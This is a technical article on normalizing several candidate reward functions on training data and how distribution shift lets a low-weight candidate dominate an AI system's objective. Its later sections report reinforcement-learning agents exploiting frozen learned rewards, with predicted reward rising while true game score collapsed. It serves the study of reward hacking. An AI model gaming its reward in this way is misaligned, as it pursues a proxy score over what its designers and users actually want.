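# Normalizing Candidate Reward Functions on the Training Distribution Under Distribution Shift

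## Uncertain rewards and the need for a common scale

A reward function assigns a number to every situation that a system might meet or bring about, and better situations get higher numbers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation) to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function therefore defines the task. A video game's score provides a ready-made reward function, but most tasks don't come with one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that is high when the egg has come out well. They instead learned the function from human judgments. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each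 one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, while a neural network was trained to assign scores that agreed with their picks.

Data of this kind rarely single out one reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give the example of an expert moving around a world of four states. At least three quite different reward functions, each with its high value in a different state, explain the expert's behaviour reasonably well. More data does not always help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that for many kinds of data, several reward functions still fit in the limit of infinite data. The same thing happens with neural networks in practice. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on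 the same data disagreed substantially about identical responses, and not merely because some models scored everything a little higher than others.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to keep several candidate reward functions, each a hypothesis about what the system should value. Each candidate is weighted by its probability, and the weights add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir compute the weights using Bayes' theorem, starting from a prior over reward functions and raising the probability of those under which the expert's choices were likely. A cruder method is to train several networks on random resamples of the data and weight them equally.

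The training distribution, P, is the distribution of situations that supplied the data for learning and comparing the candidates. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of situations the system meets or brings about when it acts. Distribution shift is the difference between P and Q, which is sometimes caused by the world but often by the system itself. For instance, a language model's reward model typically learns from answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the reward model must then score a policy that moves further from those answers as training goes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to covariate shift, a change in the inputs between fitting a model and using it, except that here the optimized policy itself defines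 the new distribution. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reward models that perform similarly on P can assign sharply different rewards once the policy has moved away from it.

### Many candidates, one function

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, R₁ and R₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. The system's obvious aim is to maximize expected reward over both chance in the world and uncertainty about which candidate is right. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is the same as maximizing a single reward function.

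The proof is short. Fix a policy. That policy visits each situation s with some expected frequency f(s), which counts later visits for less if the system discounts the future. The frequency depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward function. The value of the policy under R₁ is therefore the sum over all situations of f(s)R₁(s), and likewise for R₂. The weighted average of the two values is

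w₁ Σ f(s)R₁(s) + w₂ Σ f(s)R₂(s) = Σ f(s)[w₁R₁(s) + w₂R₂(s)].

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy under a single reward function, the mixture w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. Since the equation holds for every policy, the policy that does best on average across the candidates also does best under the mixture. The result extends to any number of candidates. Ramachandran and Amir use it to solve one ordinary problem with the mean reward function instead of a difficult minimization over the whole probability distribution.

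With fixed weights, a system that is unsure which candidate is correct and maximizes their weighted average, the mean reward function, behaves exactly like a system that is certain this function is correct. A system that expected to learn more about the candidates would have a reason to keep its options open, but the mean reward function leaves that reason out. Any caution people hope to get from representing uncertainty therefore has to come from the shape of the mean reward function, which depends on how the candidates add up.

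### The missing unit

Adding two numbers makes sense only if they are in the same unit, and reward functions do not come with one. In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, no ice cream has a utility of 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. Vanilla for certain (5) then beats an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4), and a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) beats both. Doubling all the utilities gives the three options scores of 10, 8 and 11.2, and adding 5 to the originals gives 10, 9 and 10.6, so the order stays the same. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives the general result that a utility function U representing someone's choices under risk is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that U can be replaced by αU + β, for any positive α and any β, but by no other function.

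Adding a constant to a single reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks options. In a mixture, adding a constant b to R₁ is still harmless, because it adds w₁b to the mixture everywhere and leaves every ranking the same. But multiplying R₁ by a positive number c turns the mixture into cw₁R₁ + w₂R₂, so the system chooses as if its weights were in the ratio cw₁ to w₂. With even weights and c = 1,000, the first candidate counts a thousand times as much as the second, even though the two are still considered equally likely to be right. The weights therefore do not determine what the system should do until the candidates are put on a common scale.

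Moral philosophers have met this problem too. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider a person split evenly between two views of what makes a population good: the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, and the Average View, which takes the mean. One population has four people with an average well-being of 50, for a total of 200. Another has sixteen people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. The larger population has the higher expected value, by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. Multiplying the Average View's values by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, changes nothing that matters to someone who holds that view, but it gives the smaller population the higher expected value by more than 12 million.

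Learning a reward function from comparisons, the most common source of data, does not settle its unit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the predominant method. The model gives each response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference r(y) − r(y′). Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scale seems better determined, since a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response.

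But that unit depends on how consistent the judge is. Suppose two judges have the same values, but one picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and the other, who reads more carefully, picks it 88% of the time. The model assigns the pair a difference of about 1 for the first judge and about 2 for the second, so a candidate fitted to the second judge would count double in a sum. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states the point formally by adding a temperature, a number that is larger for noisier choices. Multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring the reward weights to sum to one, which is reasonable but only a convention.

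Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of comparison reveals about a reward function. A judge who never errs reveals only an order, which stays the same when the function is multiplied by any positive number. A judge who makes mistakes reveals more, because mistakes are more common in near-ties than in clear cases, so the error rate carries information about the size of the difference. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the data are unlimited, and neither is true of real judges. Choices between gambles avoid the reliance on errors, but they determine each function only up to scale and shift, so the functions still lack a common scale.

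*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. If people have compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data do not determine how a good poem should score relative to a good recipe, even within a single candidate reward function.

### What happens without a scale

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* illustrates the danger with a simple example. In an otherwise empty universe, an agent can create one, a thousand or ten thousand people, with some level of well-being in each case. The agent is unsure between average utilitarianism, total utilitarianism and an invented theory, exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. The well-being levels below are illustrative.

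| Theory | 1 person at 10 | 1,000 people at 1 | 10,000 people at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Exponential | 20 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰⁰⁹ |

Suppose we consider only the first two theories and the first two options, and put 99% on the average theory. Creating one person has an expected value of 10, and creating a thousand has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the total theory determines the choice with a weight of only 1%. Now suppose we add the third option and give exponential utilitarianism a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The third option wins by a margin with more than 2,900 digits, although the average and total theories both rank it below the second. This can happen even if no one believes exponential utilitarianism, as long as it isn't ruled out completely.

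Armstrong concludes that the utilities need normalizing before anyone adds them. That seems right, but it doesn't mean a low-weight theory should never prevail. Greaves and Ord, who say that such a theory "overpowers" its rivals, point out that ordinary prudence works the same way. People lock their bicycles even though the chance that someone steals an unlocked one on a given day may be under 5%, because turning a key is so little trouble compared with losing the bicycle. High stakes ought to count for something, but not when they are high only because of the choice of unit. Telling the two cases apart requires a unit that means the same thing for every candidate.

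A fixed unit may not be enough either. Greaves and Ord consider adding one person, whose life is worth living but below the average, to an existing population. On the Total View this is a gain equal to that person's well-being, whatever the population's size, while on the Average View it is a loss that shrinks towards zero as the population grows. So if the exchange rate between the views doesn't change with population size, and credence in the Total View is above zero, the Total View determines the choice once the population is large enough, even if the rate looked fair for small populations.

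Some philosophers think there is no common unit for comparing theories. Greaves and Ord describe two approaches among those who disagree. The first uses the content of the theories. If two theories agree about some range of cases, their units are set equal there. The second uses only the numbers and equalizes, for example, the distance between the best and worst options or the variance across options. This works even for theories with nothing in common, but someone has to choose which options to measure over. Machine learning researchers have usually taken the second approach, with the training data as the options. For instance, Christiano and colleagues normalized each of their reward predictors separately before averaging them.

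### Goodhart's law and two candidates

Even a well-scaled mixture is still a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi quote in its popular form in *On the strength of goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two versions of the law matter for mixtures. The first is the regressional version, in which the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the option with the highest proxy score also favours options whose error raises their score. The best-scoring answer out of a thousand is probably good, but probably not as good as its score suggests.

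In the extremal version, optimization pushes the system into situations where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, which ties this version closely to distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes policies that learn to write unnecessarily long answers, which score well with the reward model but are less useful to the reader. Length may well have correlated with quality among the answers that people judged, but that correlation is no guide to answers several times as long. Researchers disagree about whether hedging across several candidate reward functions protects against this problem, and Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that it does.

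The smallest case that combines these problems has two features and two candidate reward functions. Feature x is task quality. Feature y is a side effect of how the system does the task, and it hardly varies in training. Candidate A is x alone. Candidate B is 0.01x + 0.05y, so it also rewards the side effect. A and B rank cases almost identically on the training distribution.

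## How candidates are normalized on training data

An unnormalized average of A and B would reflect A almost entirely, because A's values happen to be about a hundred times larger. With equal weights, the average is ½x + ½(0.01x + 0.05y) = 0.505x + 0.025y. Normalization removes this imbalance by giving every candidate the same standard deviation over situations from the training distribution P.

### The procedure

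The first step is to draw a sample of situations from P. For a language model this might be several thousand answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Every candidate scores every situation in the sample, so each candidate ends up with its own list of numbers. Call the mean of candidate i's list μᵢ and its standard deviation σᵢ. The candidate's normalized reward in any situation s, inside the sample or outside it, is

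Zᵢ(s) = (Rᵢ(s) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The system multiplies each normalized reward by the candidate's weight and adds the results:

M(s) = w₁Z₁(s) + w₂Z₂(s) + … + wₙZₙ(s).

Subtracting the mean sets the reward for an average training situation to 0, and dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 1 equal to one standard deviation on the training data.

This solves the problem of the missing unit. Suppose someone multiplies Rᵢ by 1,000 and adds 7. The mean becomes 1,000μᵢ + 7 and the standard deviation becomes 1,000σᵢ, so the 7s and the 1,000s cancel and Zᵢ stays the same. A candidate fitted to a more careful judge no longer gets double the weight. But normalizing also removes any information the judges' error rates gave about how strong their preferences were.

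Only the division affects what the system chooses. Multiplying out the formula gives

M(s) = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)Rᵢ(s) − Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ,

and the second sum is the same number in every situation. (It could still matter if some episodes ran longer than others and so collected the constant more often, or if the system combined the candidates by some rule other than the average.) What remains is a weighted sum of the original candidates in which wᵢ/σᵢ has replaced wᵢ. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the same effective weights for language models that learn from several rewards at once.

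For A and B, suppose that on P the task quality x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the side effect y has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Then σ is 1 for A and √(0.01² + (0.05 × 0.01)²), or about 0.01, for B. Normalized A is still x. Dividing B by its σ multiplies both of its coefficients by about a hundred, so normalized B is about x + 5y. The equal-weight mixture is now about x + 2.5y. The two normalized candidates agree closely on the training data because 5y has a standard deviation of only 0.05 there.

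Normalization can still change how the mixture ranks ordinary training cases. For example, if one case has x = 1 and y = 0 and another has x = 0.98 and y = 0.01, the first scores higher under the raw average (0.505 to about 0.495), but the second scores higher under the normalized mixture (about 1.004 to 0.999). *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a paper on training planning agents for mobile devices, raises this as an objection to normalizing reward components separately. Its method keeps the components summed as they are and sets a minimum for the number that divides the sum, so that small differences do not grow too large. The objection has force when engineers chose the components' units on purpose, but if a fitting procedure left the units arbitrary, there is no particular reason to preserve the raw ranking.

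A candidate that gives every sampled situation the same score has a standard deviation of zero, so normalizing it would mean dividing by zero. To prevent this, engineers usually add a small constant to the denominator. Olaleye and colleagues use 0.0001, which caps a candidate's effective weight at 10,000 times its stated weight, a high limit for a candidate that varied only slightly in training.

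The last decision is whether to freeze μᵢ and σᵢ after computing them once or refresh them from newer situations. Freezing them keeps M the same function throughout training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) refreshes them, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of outputs. Each refresh changes the effective weights wᵢ/σᵢ, so the system is no longer maximizing one fixed function. *K-Score* (2026) adds that running estimates depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, such as how quickly to discount old data, and become a problem when rewards shift because the policy is learning.

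### Why equal spread

Standard deviation is one of several quantities a designer could equalize. The best-developed argument for it comes from moral philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with their "principle of equal say", which holds that two theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over decisions.

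Choosing units so that theories agree on one convenient value can let a theory with very low credence determine the choice. If we make utilitarianism and a near-absolute ban on lying agree on the value of a life, a credence of 0.0001% in the ban is enough to rule out lying to save billions of people, much as a tiny credence in exponential utilitarianism determined the choice of population.

To make "equal say" precise, the three philosophers start from a theory that assigns every option the same value. Such a theory has no say, because adding it to a mixture changes no decision. They define a theory's say as its distance from the nearest uniform theory.

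Suppose there are two options, and one theory gives them values of −4 and 1. The nearest uniform theory gives both options the mean, −1.5. Each value is 2.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.5. Another theory gives the options values of 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Before normalization, the first theory has five times as much influence as the second. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation gives −1.6 and 0.4 for the first theory and 6 and 8 for the second, so the gap between the options is now 2 under both.

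The same reasoning works for any number of options n. The constant with the smallest total squared distance from a list of values is the mean, so the nearest uniform theory assigns the mean to every option. The straight-line distance to it is √(Σ(value − mean)²), which is √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distance means equal standard deviation.

This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Other notions of distance lead to other rules, such as equalizing the range from worst to best, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that the straight-line measure isn't obviously right. They therefore offer a second argument, based on voting power. If we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory before knowing how credence will be divided among them all, decisions will favor that theory slightly more often and will be slightly better on average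 by its standards. For the theories to have equal say, this improvement must be the same size for each of them, in the normalized units. MacAskill and colleagues prove that only equalizing the variance (the square of the standard deviation) achieves this. If we count only how often the extra credence changes a decision, and ignore how much the decision matters, we should equalize the average gap between two options instead.

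They tentatively favour equal variance over other statistical methods, but don't argue that statistical methods are better than other ways of comparing theories. They also discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. On this view, if a theory implies that most choices hardly matter, scaling it up to give it an equal say misrepresents it. They disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories truly compare, but they think it is more clearly useful when there is no fact about how theories compare, or when we want to keep extreme theories from determining every choice.

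Learned reward functions often fit the first description because the fitting procedure leaves their units arbitrary. But the argument for equal influence also depends on which situations we use to measure the spread, and machine learning differs from the philosophical proposal on this point.

### What becomes equal, and where

MacAskill and colleagues measure spread over all the options in all the decisions an agent might face. They weight the options by the agent's fundamental prior, meaning its probabilities before it has any evidence. They reject the simpler approach of normalizing separately within each decision because it would erase differences in stakes. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. The simpler approach can also produce cycles, in which the agent picks the first option over the second, the second over the third,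 and the third over the first.

Normalizing on training data uses P in place of that prior. Each candidate's normalized reward then has a standard deviation of exactly 1 over the sample from P, and about 1 over P itself if the sample is large. A candidate's influence over a set of situations is its weight times the standard deviation of its normalized reward in those situations. On P, influence equals weight, so a candidate with 30% of the probability has 30% of the total influence.

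The candidates have equal spread only over the training distribution P as a whole. For a particular pair of training situations, one candidate may assign very different rewards while another assigns nearly the same reward to both. Normalization should preserve these differences if it is to account for how much is at stake according to each candidate. The candidates may also have very different ranges, and the calculation doesn't fix their spread over any other distribution, including the deployment distribution Q.

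If a theory is indifferent between all the options, MacAskill and colleagues leave its values unchanged, since its scale cannot affect any decision. That is sound when the spread is measured over everything the agent might ever choose. But a candidate that is flat on P may still vary a great deal elsewhere, and then its scale matters once the distribution changes.

Candidates with equal spread can also reinforce one another if they are correlated. Olaleye and colleagues show that the covariance between a normalized reward and the weighted sum is the reward's own weight plus the other weights, each multiplied by its reward's correlation with the first. Suppose three candidates each have a weight of one third, the first two are identical on P, and the third is uncorrelated with them. The covariance is two thirds for each of the first two and one third for the third. In experiments that trained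 a language model to call software tools, Olaleye and colleagues estimated that correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

Whether double-counting overlapping candidates needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If the weights are probabilities, two identical candidates with a combined weight of two thirds represent one view with that probability, and the mixture should follow it more closely. If the weights express how much a designer cares about qualities such as accuracy and length, counting the overlap twice may be a mistake. Removing the correlations before adding the rewards can also do harm. In a mathematics task where two rewards were nearly identical, Olaleye and colleagues found that this correction gave one of them a negative effective weight, and that reward's average fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

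### Normalization in working systems

Christiano and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as the one above. Their system usually had three reward predictors, each normalized to have a mean of zero and the same constant standard deviation. They described normalization as a typical preprocessing step that was particularly appropriate in their case because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. They did not specify which sample they used to compute the means and standard deviations.

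The common target was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. The choice of target doesn't affect the predictors' relative weights, because it scales them all equally. Christiano and colleagues chose 0.05 so they could keep the training settings that already worked with the games' real scores, and noted that adjusting those settings instead would have had the same effect.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, normalized the reward model's output on its own training data. They kept all the judged pairs of video clips in an annotation buffer, which grew from 500 pairs to 6,800 on the full schedule. Every 100,000 steps, they rescaled the output to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over this buffer. They found the value 0.05 by experiment and considered it important for stable training, because deep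 reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. They used a single reward model, so the rescaling did not affect the balance between candidates.

Recent systems often combine different kinds of rewards. These are usually parts of a known goal, such as accuracy and formatting, so their weights express importance rather than the probability that a hypothesis is correct, but the arithmetic is the same. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a medical question-answering model on a mixture of yes-or-no checks and continuous scores from reward models. Before reinforcement learning starts, the fine-tuned model writes many answers to validation questions. Xu and colleagues compute each reward's mean and standard deviation on those answers and then keep both fixed, which they call reference-frozen normalization. They also clip each normalized reward, for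 example at 5 standard deviations either way, to limit extreme values.

They normalize because rewards with large numerical ranges would otherwise outweigh smaller but critical ones. They freeze the normalization statistics because the model changes quickly in early training, so statistics computed during training would fluctuate, which would keep changing the objective and make the updates oscillate.

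Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the frozen scale while adjusting the weights during training so that every reward made up the same share of the total. Formatting was easier to learn than medical reasoning, so its score rose and the method cut its weight. The model then got worse at formatting, the weight went back up, and the cycle repeated. The model's use of an image-search function collapsed between steps 200 and 400. A different scheme raised the weights of rewards on which the model was weak or unsure and lowered those of redundant rewards. It avoided the collapse, and in a blind review of 100 hard cases, physicians found 9 severe errors with this scheme and 21 with equal shares. Both schemes used the frozen statistics, so the comparison is evidence about how to set weights but doesn't show whether freezing helped.

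*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) normalizes rewards for robots with a mean and standard deviation that are estimated once for each task and then frozen. Its reward model learns from successful demonstrations and scores each movement by how well it matches what a successful robot would do next. For online learning in simulation, the statistics come from trial runs before policy training. For offline learning on real robots, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset, they come from that dataset, which combines 50 human demonstrations with 50 attempts by an earlier policy.

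They normalize because shifting and rescaling a reward preserves the order of its scores over time while putting different reward models on comparable scales, and they fix the statistics so that the reward stays the same throughout training. Like Ibarz and colleagues, they train on one reward at a time, so they show how freezing works in practice but don't test how it affects a mixture of rewards.

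### When the reward model stops receiving labels

Christiano and colleagues normally collected human judgments throughout training, so that people kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour. In one experiment they instead collected all the judgments at the beginning, and the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explained that the situations the agent visits change as it learns, so a predictor trained only on early behaviour captures just part of the true reward.

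Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not play significantly better in any of the nine games, even though they had good feedback from a fully trained reward model from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and their predicted reward kept rising while their actual game score collapsed.

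The new agents discovered weaknesses in the frozen models. The learned rewards generally matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. While annotators were still providing labels, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

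Both experiments show a learned reward failing under distribution shift, but neither isolates normalization as the cause. Ibarz and colleagues used one reward model, and changing its scale would not change how it ranks behaviours. A poor scale could have made learning unstable, but it could not have made a loophole the highest-scoring behaviour. The Pong experiment used several predictors, so their relative scales could have contributed to the failure. But Christiano and colleagues varied the timing of the labels, and predictors trained on the same early games could easily have made the same errors.

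Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to close a microwave using either their own reward model or an existing one, Robo-Dopamine, and normalized both with fixed statistics from before training. At the fifth of training checkpoints with the highest predicted reward, the robot succeeded in every trial with their model and in 0.5% of trials with Robo-Dopamine. The normalization procedure was the same, so the difference came from the reward models. Testing the effect of normalization would require at least two candidates and changing only the sample used to compute μᵢ and σᵢ, while keeping the candidates and their weights fixed.

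## How a candidate gains influence outside the training data

On the training distribution P, a normalized candidate's influence equals its weight. On the deployment distribution Q, the candidates keep their divisors from the training data, but their values may spread out by very different amounts. A candidate's weight can then be a poor guide to its effect on the system's behavior.

### The influence formula

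Write σₖ(P) for the standard deviation of candidate k's raw values on P, and σₖ(Q) for the standard deviation on Q. Subtracting the mean leaves the spread alone, and dividing by σₖ(P) divides the spread by σₖ(P), on Q as well as on P. The normalized reward Zₖ therefore has a spread of σₖ(Q)/σₖ(P) on Q, and the candidate's influence there is

wₖ × σₖ(Q)/σₖ(P).

The ratio σₖ(Q)/σₖ(P) is the candidate's magnification. If Q is the same as P, every magnification is 1 and the formula returns the weight. Like the normalized reward, the magnification doesn't depend on units. The balance between candidates changes only if their magnifications differ, so if every magnification were 10, the weights would still describe the mixture correctly.

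The formula covers a whole distribution of situations, and it can miss a shift that affects all of them equally. Suppose a side effect sits at the same high level everywhere in deployment. It then has almost no spread on Q, yet it matters a great deal to whether the system should enter those situations at all. For a choice between a familiar option a and a novel option b, the relevant quantity is

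M(b) − M(a) = Σ wₖ[Rₖ(b) − Rₖ(a)]/σₖ(P).

A candidate's influence on the choice is its weight times the gap between the rewards it gives the options, measured in standard deviations of its rewards on the training distribution. A candidate with a weight of 0.1 and a gap of 50 standard deviations has as much influence as one with a weight of 1 and a gap of 5.

### How the side effect takes over

In this example, candidate A (task quality x) has a weight of 0.9 and candidate B (0.01x + 0.05y) has a weight of 0.1. With the same training spreads as before, 1 for x and 0.01 for the side effect y, A and B correlate at about 0.999 on P. In deployment, y has a spread of 10, while x still has a spread of 1. B's spread therefore rises from about 0.01 to √(0.01² + (0.05 × 10)²), or about 0.5.

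| Candidate | Weight | Spread on P | Spread on Q | Magnification | Influence on Q, raw | Influence on Q, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 5 |

Normalization raises B's share of the total influence in deployment from about 5% on the raw scales (0.05 out of 0.95) to about 85% (5 out of 5.9).

The normalized mixture multiplies out to roughly x + 0.5y. In training the second term has a spread of 0.005, so the mixture is practically indistinguishable from A on training data. In deployment the same term has a spread of 5, and the correlation between the mixture and A drops to about 0.2. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe the limiting case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They study rewards whose correlation with a proxy is fixed under a reference policy, the behaviour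 that generates the training distribution. The correlation requirement does not constrain the reward in states that policy never visits, so a reward that satisfies it can be arbitrarily bad there.

The same effect appears in a single choice between a familiar option that does the task very well with no side effect (x = 2, y = 0) and a novel option that does an average job with a large side effect (x = 0, y = 10). A contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in favour of the familiar option. B's raw values differ by only 0.48, but that is 48 training standard deviations, so B contributes 4.8 in favour of the novel option, and the system picks it. The system picks the novel option once y passes about 4, whereas on the raw scales y would have to pass 360. A system that can search through many novel options can therefore raise its score by finding ones with large y.

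Suppose we move a weight of 0.001 from B to a third candidate, C, which is y. C has a spread of 0.01 in training and 10 in deployment, so its magnification is 1,000. Its influence is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, slightly more than A's 0.9, even though C has one chance in a thousand of being right and A has nine in ten. On the raw scales, C's influence would have been 0.01.

League tables have a simpler version of this problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who scores staff by averaging publications, teaching and office work with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have variances of 1, publications matter 49 times as much as teaching, measured by squared correlation with the final score. Dividing each indicator by its standard deviation fixes this for the staff in the data, but not for a new group in which,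 say, teaching varies far more.

### Small divisors and growth off the training data

A magnification can be large because the divisor is small or because the candidate's values grow once the system leaves the training data. B's magnification seems to come from a small divisor. Its raw spread in deployment is only 0.5, half of A's, but dividing by 0.01 turns that into 50. On this description, normalization creates the problem, since B had only 5% of the influence without it.

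By comparison, the candidate B′ = x + 5y has a training spread of almost exactly 1, so normalization leaves it nearly unchanged, but its deployment spread is about 50. With a weight of 0.1, it has about 85% of the influence in deployment with or without normalization. Normalization fails to fix the problem here but does not cause it. The divisor, measured on P, is ordinary in size and does not reflect how much the spread grows elsewhere.

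But B′ is B multiplied by 100. The two functions rank all options and gambles identically, and normalization turns them into the same function. So whether normalization created the problem or only left it unsolved depends on whether the factor of 100 was meaningful.

Normalization damages the mixture if the candidates share a unit. Suppose A and B both estimate a patient's future years of healthy life. Then the 0.01 in B means that task quality adds a hundredth of the healthy life that A attributes to it, and normalization discards that information by scaling B up a hundredfold. If a fitting procedure instead left B's unit arbitrary, B's 5% share on the raw scales was also arbitrary. It was no more correct than the 85% share after normalization, so there is no correct original mixture to restore. Comparing a candidate's share before and after normalization therefore tests for harm only when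 the raw numbers were comparable.

Skipping normalization would bring back the imbalance between raw scales. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, gives an example in which the variance of one of three raw rewards makes up about 91% of the sum of all the variances and covariances.

### The largest possible magnification

How bad can this get? For candidates that are linear in a set of features, there is an exact answer. Let φ be the list of a situation's features and let a candidate's reward be θ·φ, where θ lists its coefficients. Let Σ_P and Σ_Q be the covariance matrices of the features on P and Q. The candidate's variance on P is θᵀΣ_Pθ and its variance on Q is θᵀΣ_Qθ, so

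magnification² = θᵀΣ_Qθ / θᵀΣ_Pθ.

We can find the largest value by changing coordinates so that the features are uncorrelated and each has a spread of 1 on P. With u = Σ_P^(1/2)θ, the denominator becomes uᵀu and the numerator becomes uᵀHu, where H = Σ_P^(−1/2)Σ_QΣ_P^(−1/2). Because H is symmetric, the largest value of uᵀHu/uᵀu is the largest eigenvalue of H, which we call λ. It is also the top generalized eigenvalue of Σ_Q and Σ_P, meaning the largest λ for which Σ_Qθ = λΣ_Pθ has a nonzero solution θ. The largest possible magnification is √λ. Liu and colleagues use the same change of coordinates, called whitening, to simplify their search for the worst linear reward.

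In the example, Σ_P and Σ_Q are diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.0001 for Σ_P and 1 and 100 for Σ_Q. The generalized eigenvalues are 1 and 1,000,000, so the maximum magnification is 1,000, the square root of the larger, and C reaches it. Any other candidate's squared magnification is an average of the two eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the candidate's training variance that comes from each feature. For B, only 0.25% comes from y, but that share of 1,000,000 is about 2,500, which gives a magnification of about 50. A candidate can therefore get nearly all of its variance from task quality in training and still get most of it from the side effect in deployment.

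Adding features can raise the maximum magnification but never lower it, because every old candidate is still available. If a feature varies on Q but not on P, the magnification has no upper limit. If no situation could be more than a fixed number of times as likely under Q as under P, that would cap the magnification of every candidate, linear or not.

Reinforcement learning theory uses almost the same quantity for a different purpose. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines a relative condition number κ as the largest ratio of θᵀΣθ under two distributions, the learner's starting distribution and one based on a policy it hopes to match. The paper's main guarantee assumes that κ is finite and includes a term that grows with √κ, because an estimation error that is small on the first distribution can be much larger on the second. Each Σ averages squares and products of features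 without subtracting their means, so κ also reflects a shift in a feature's mean, which the spread misses.

### Why the weights do not correct the problem

Learning cannot be relied on to lower a misleading candidate's weight before the candidate does harm. Bayes' theorem changes the ratio of two candidates' weights only to the extent that they give different probabilities to the data. Candidates that agree on P give the same probability to data from P, so their weights stay in the ratio set by the prior. The same holds for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can use that behaviour alone to tell apart two reward functions that both lead to it.

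A and B differ slightly on P, so comparisons from P carry a little information. Suppose that A is right, the features are normally distributed, and judges compare random pairs of training situations, following the Bradley–Terry formula exactly with the normalized rewards as scores. For a typical pair, A and B then predict choice probabilities that differ by less than two percentage points. Reducing B's weight from 10% to 2% would take about 3,800 comparisons on average, and at 2% B's influence in deployment would still equal A's. Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,800 comparisons in total on their full schedule. If y had a training spread of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the reduction would take about a hundred times as many comparisons, and long before that the judges' departures from the formula would matter more than the difference between A and B.

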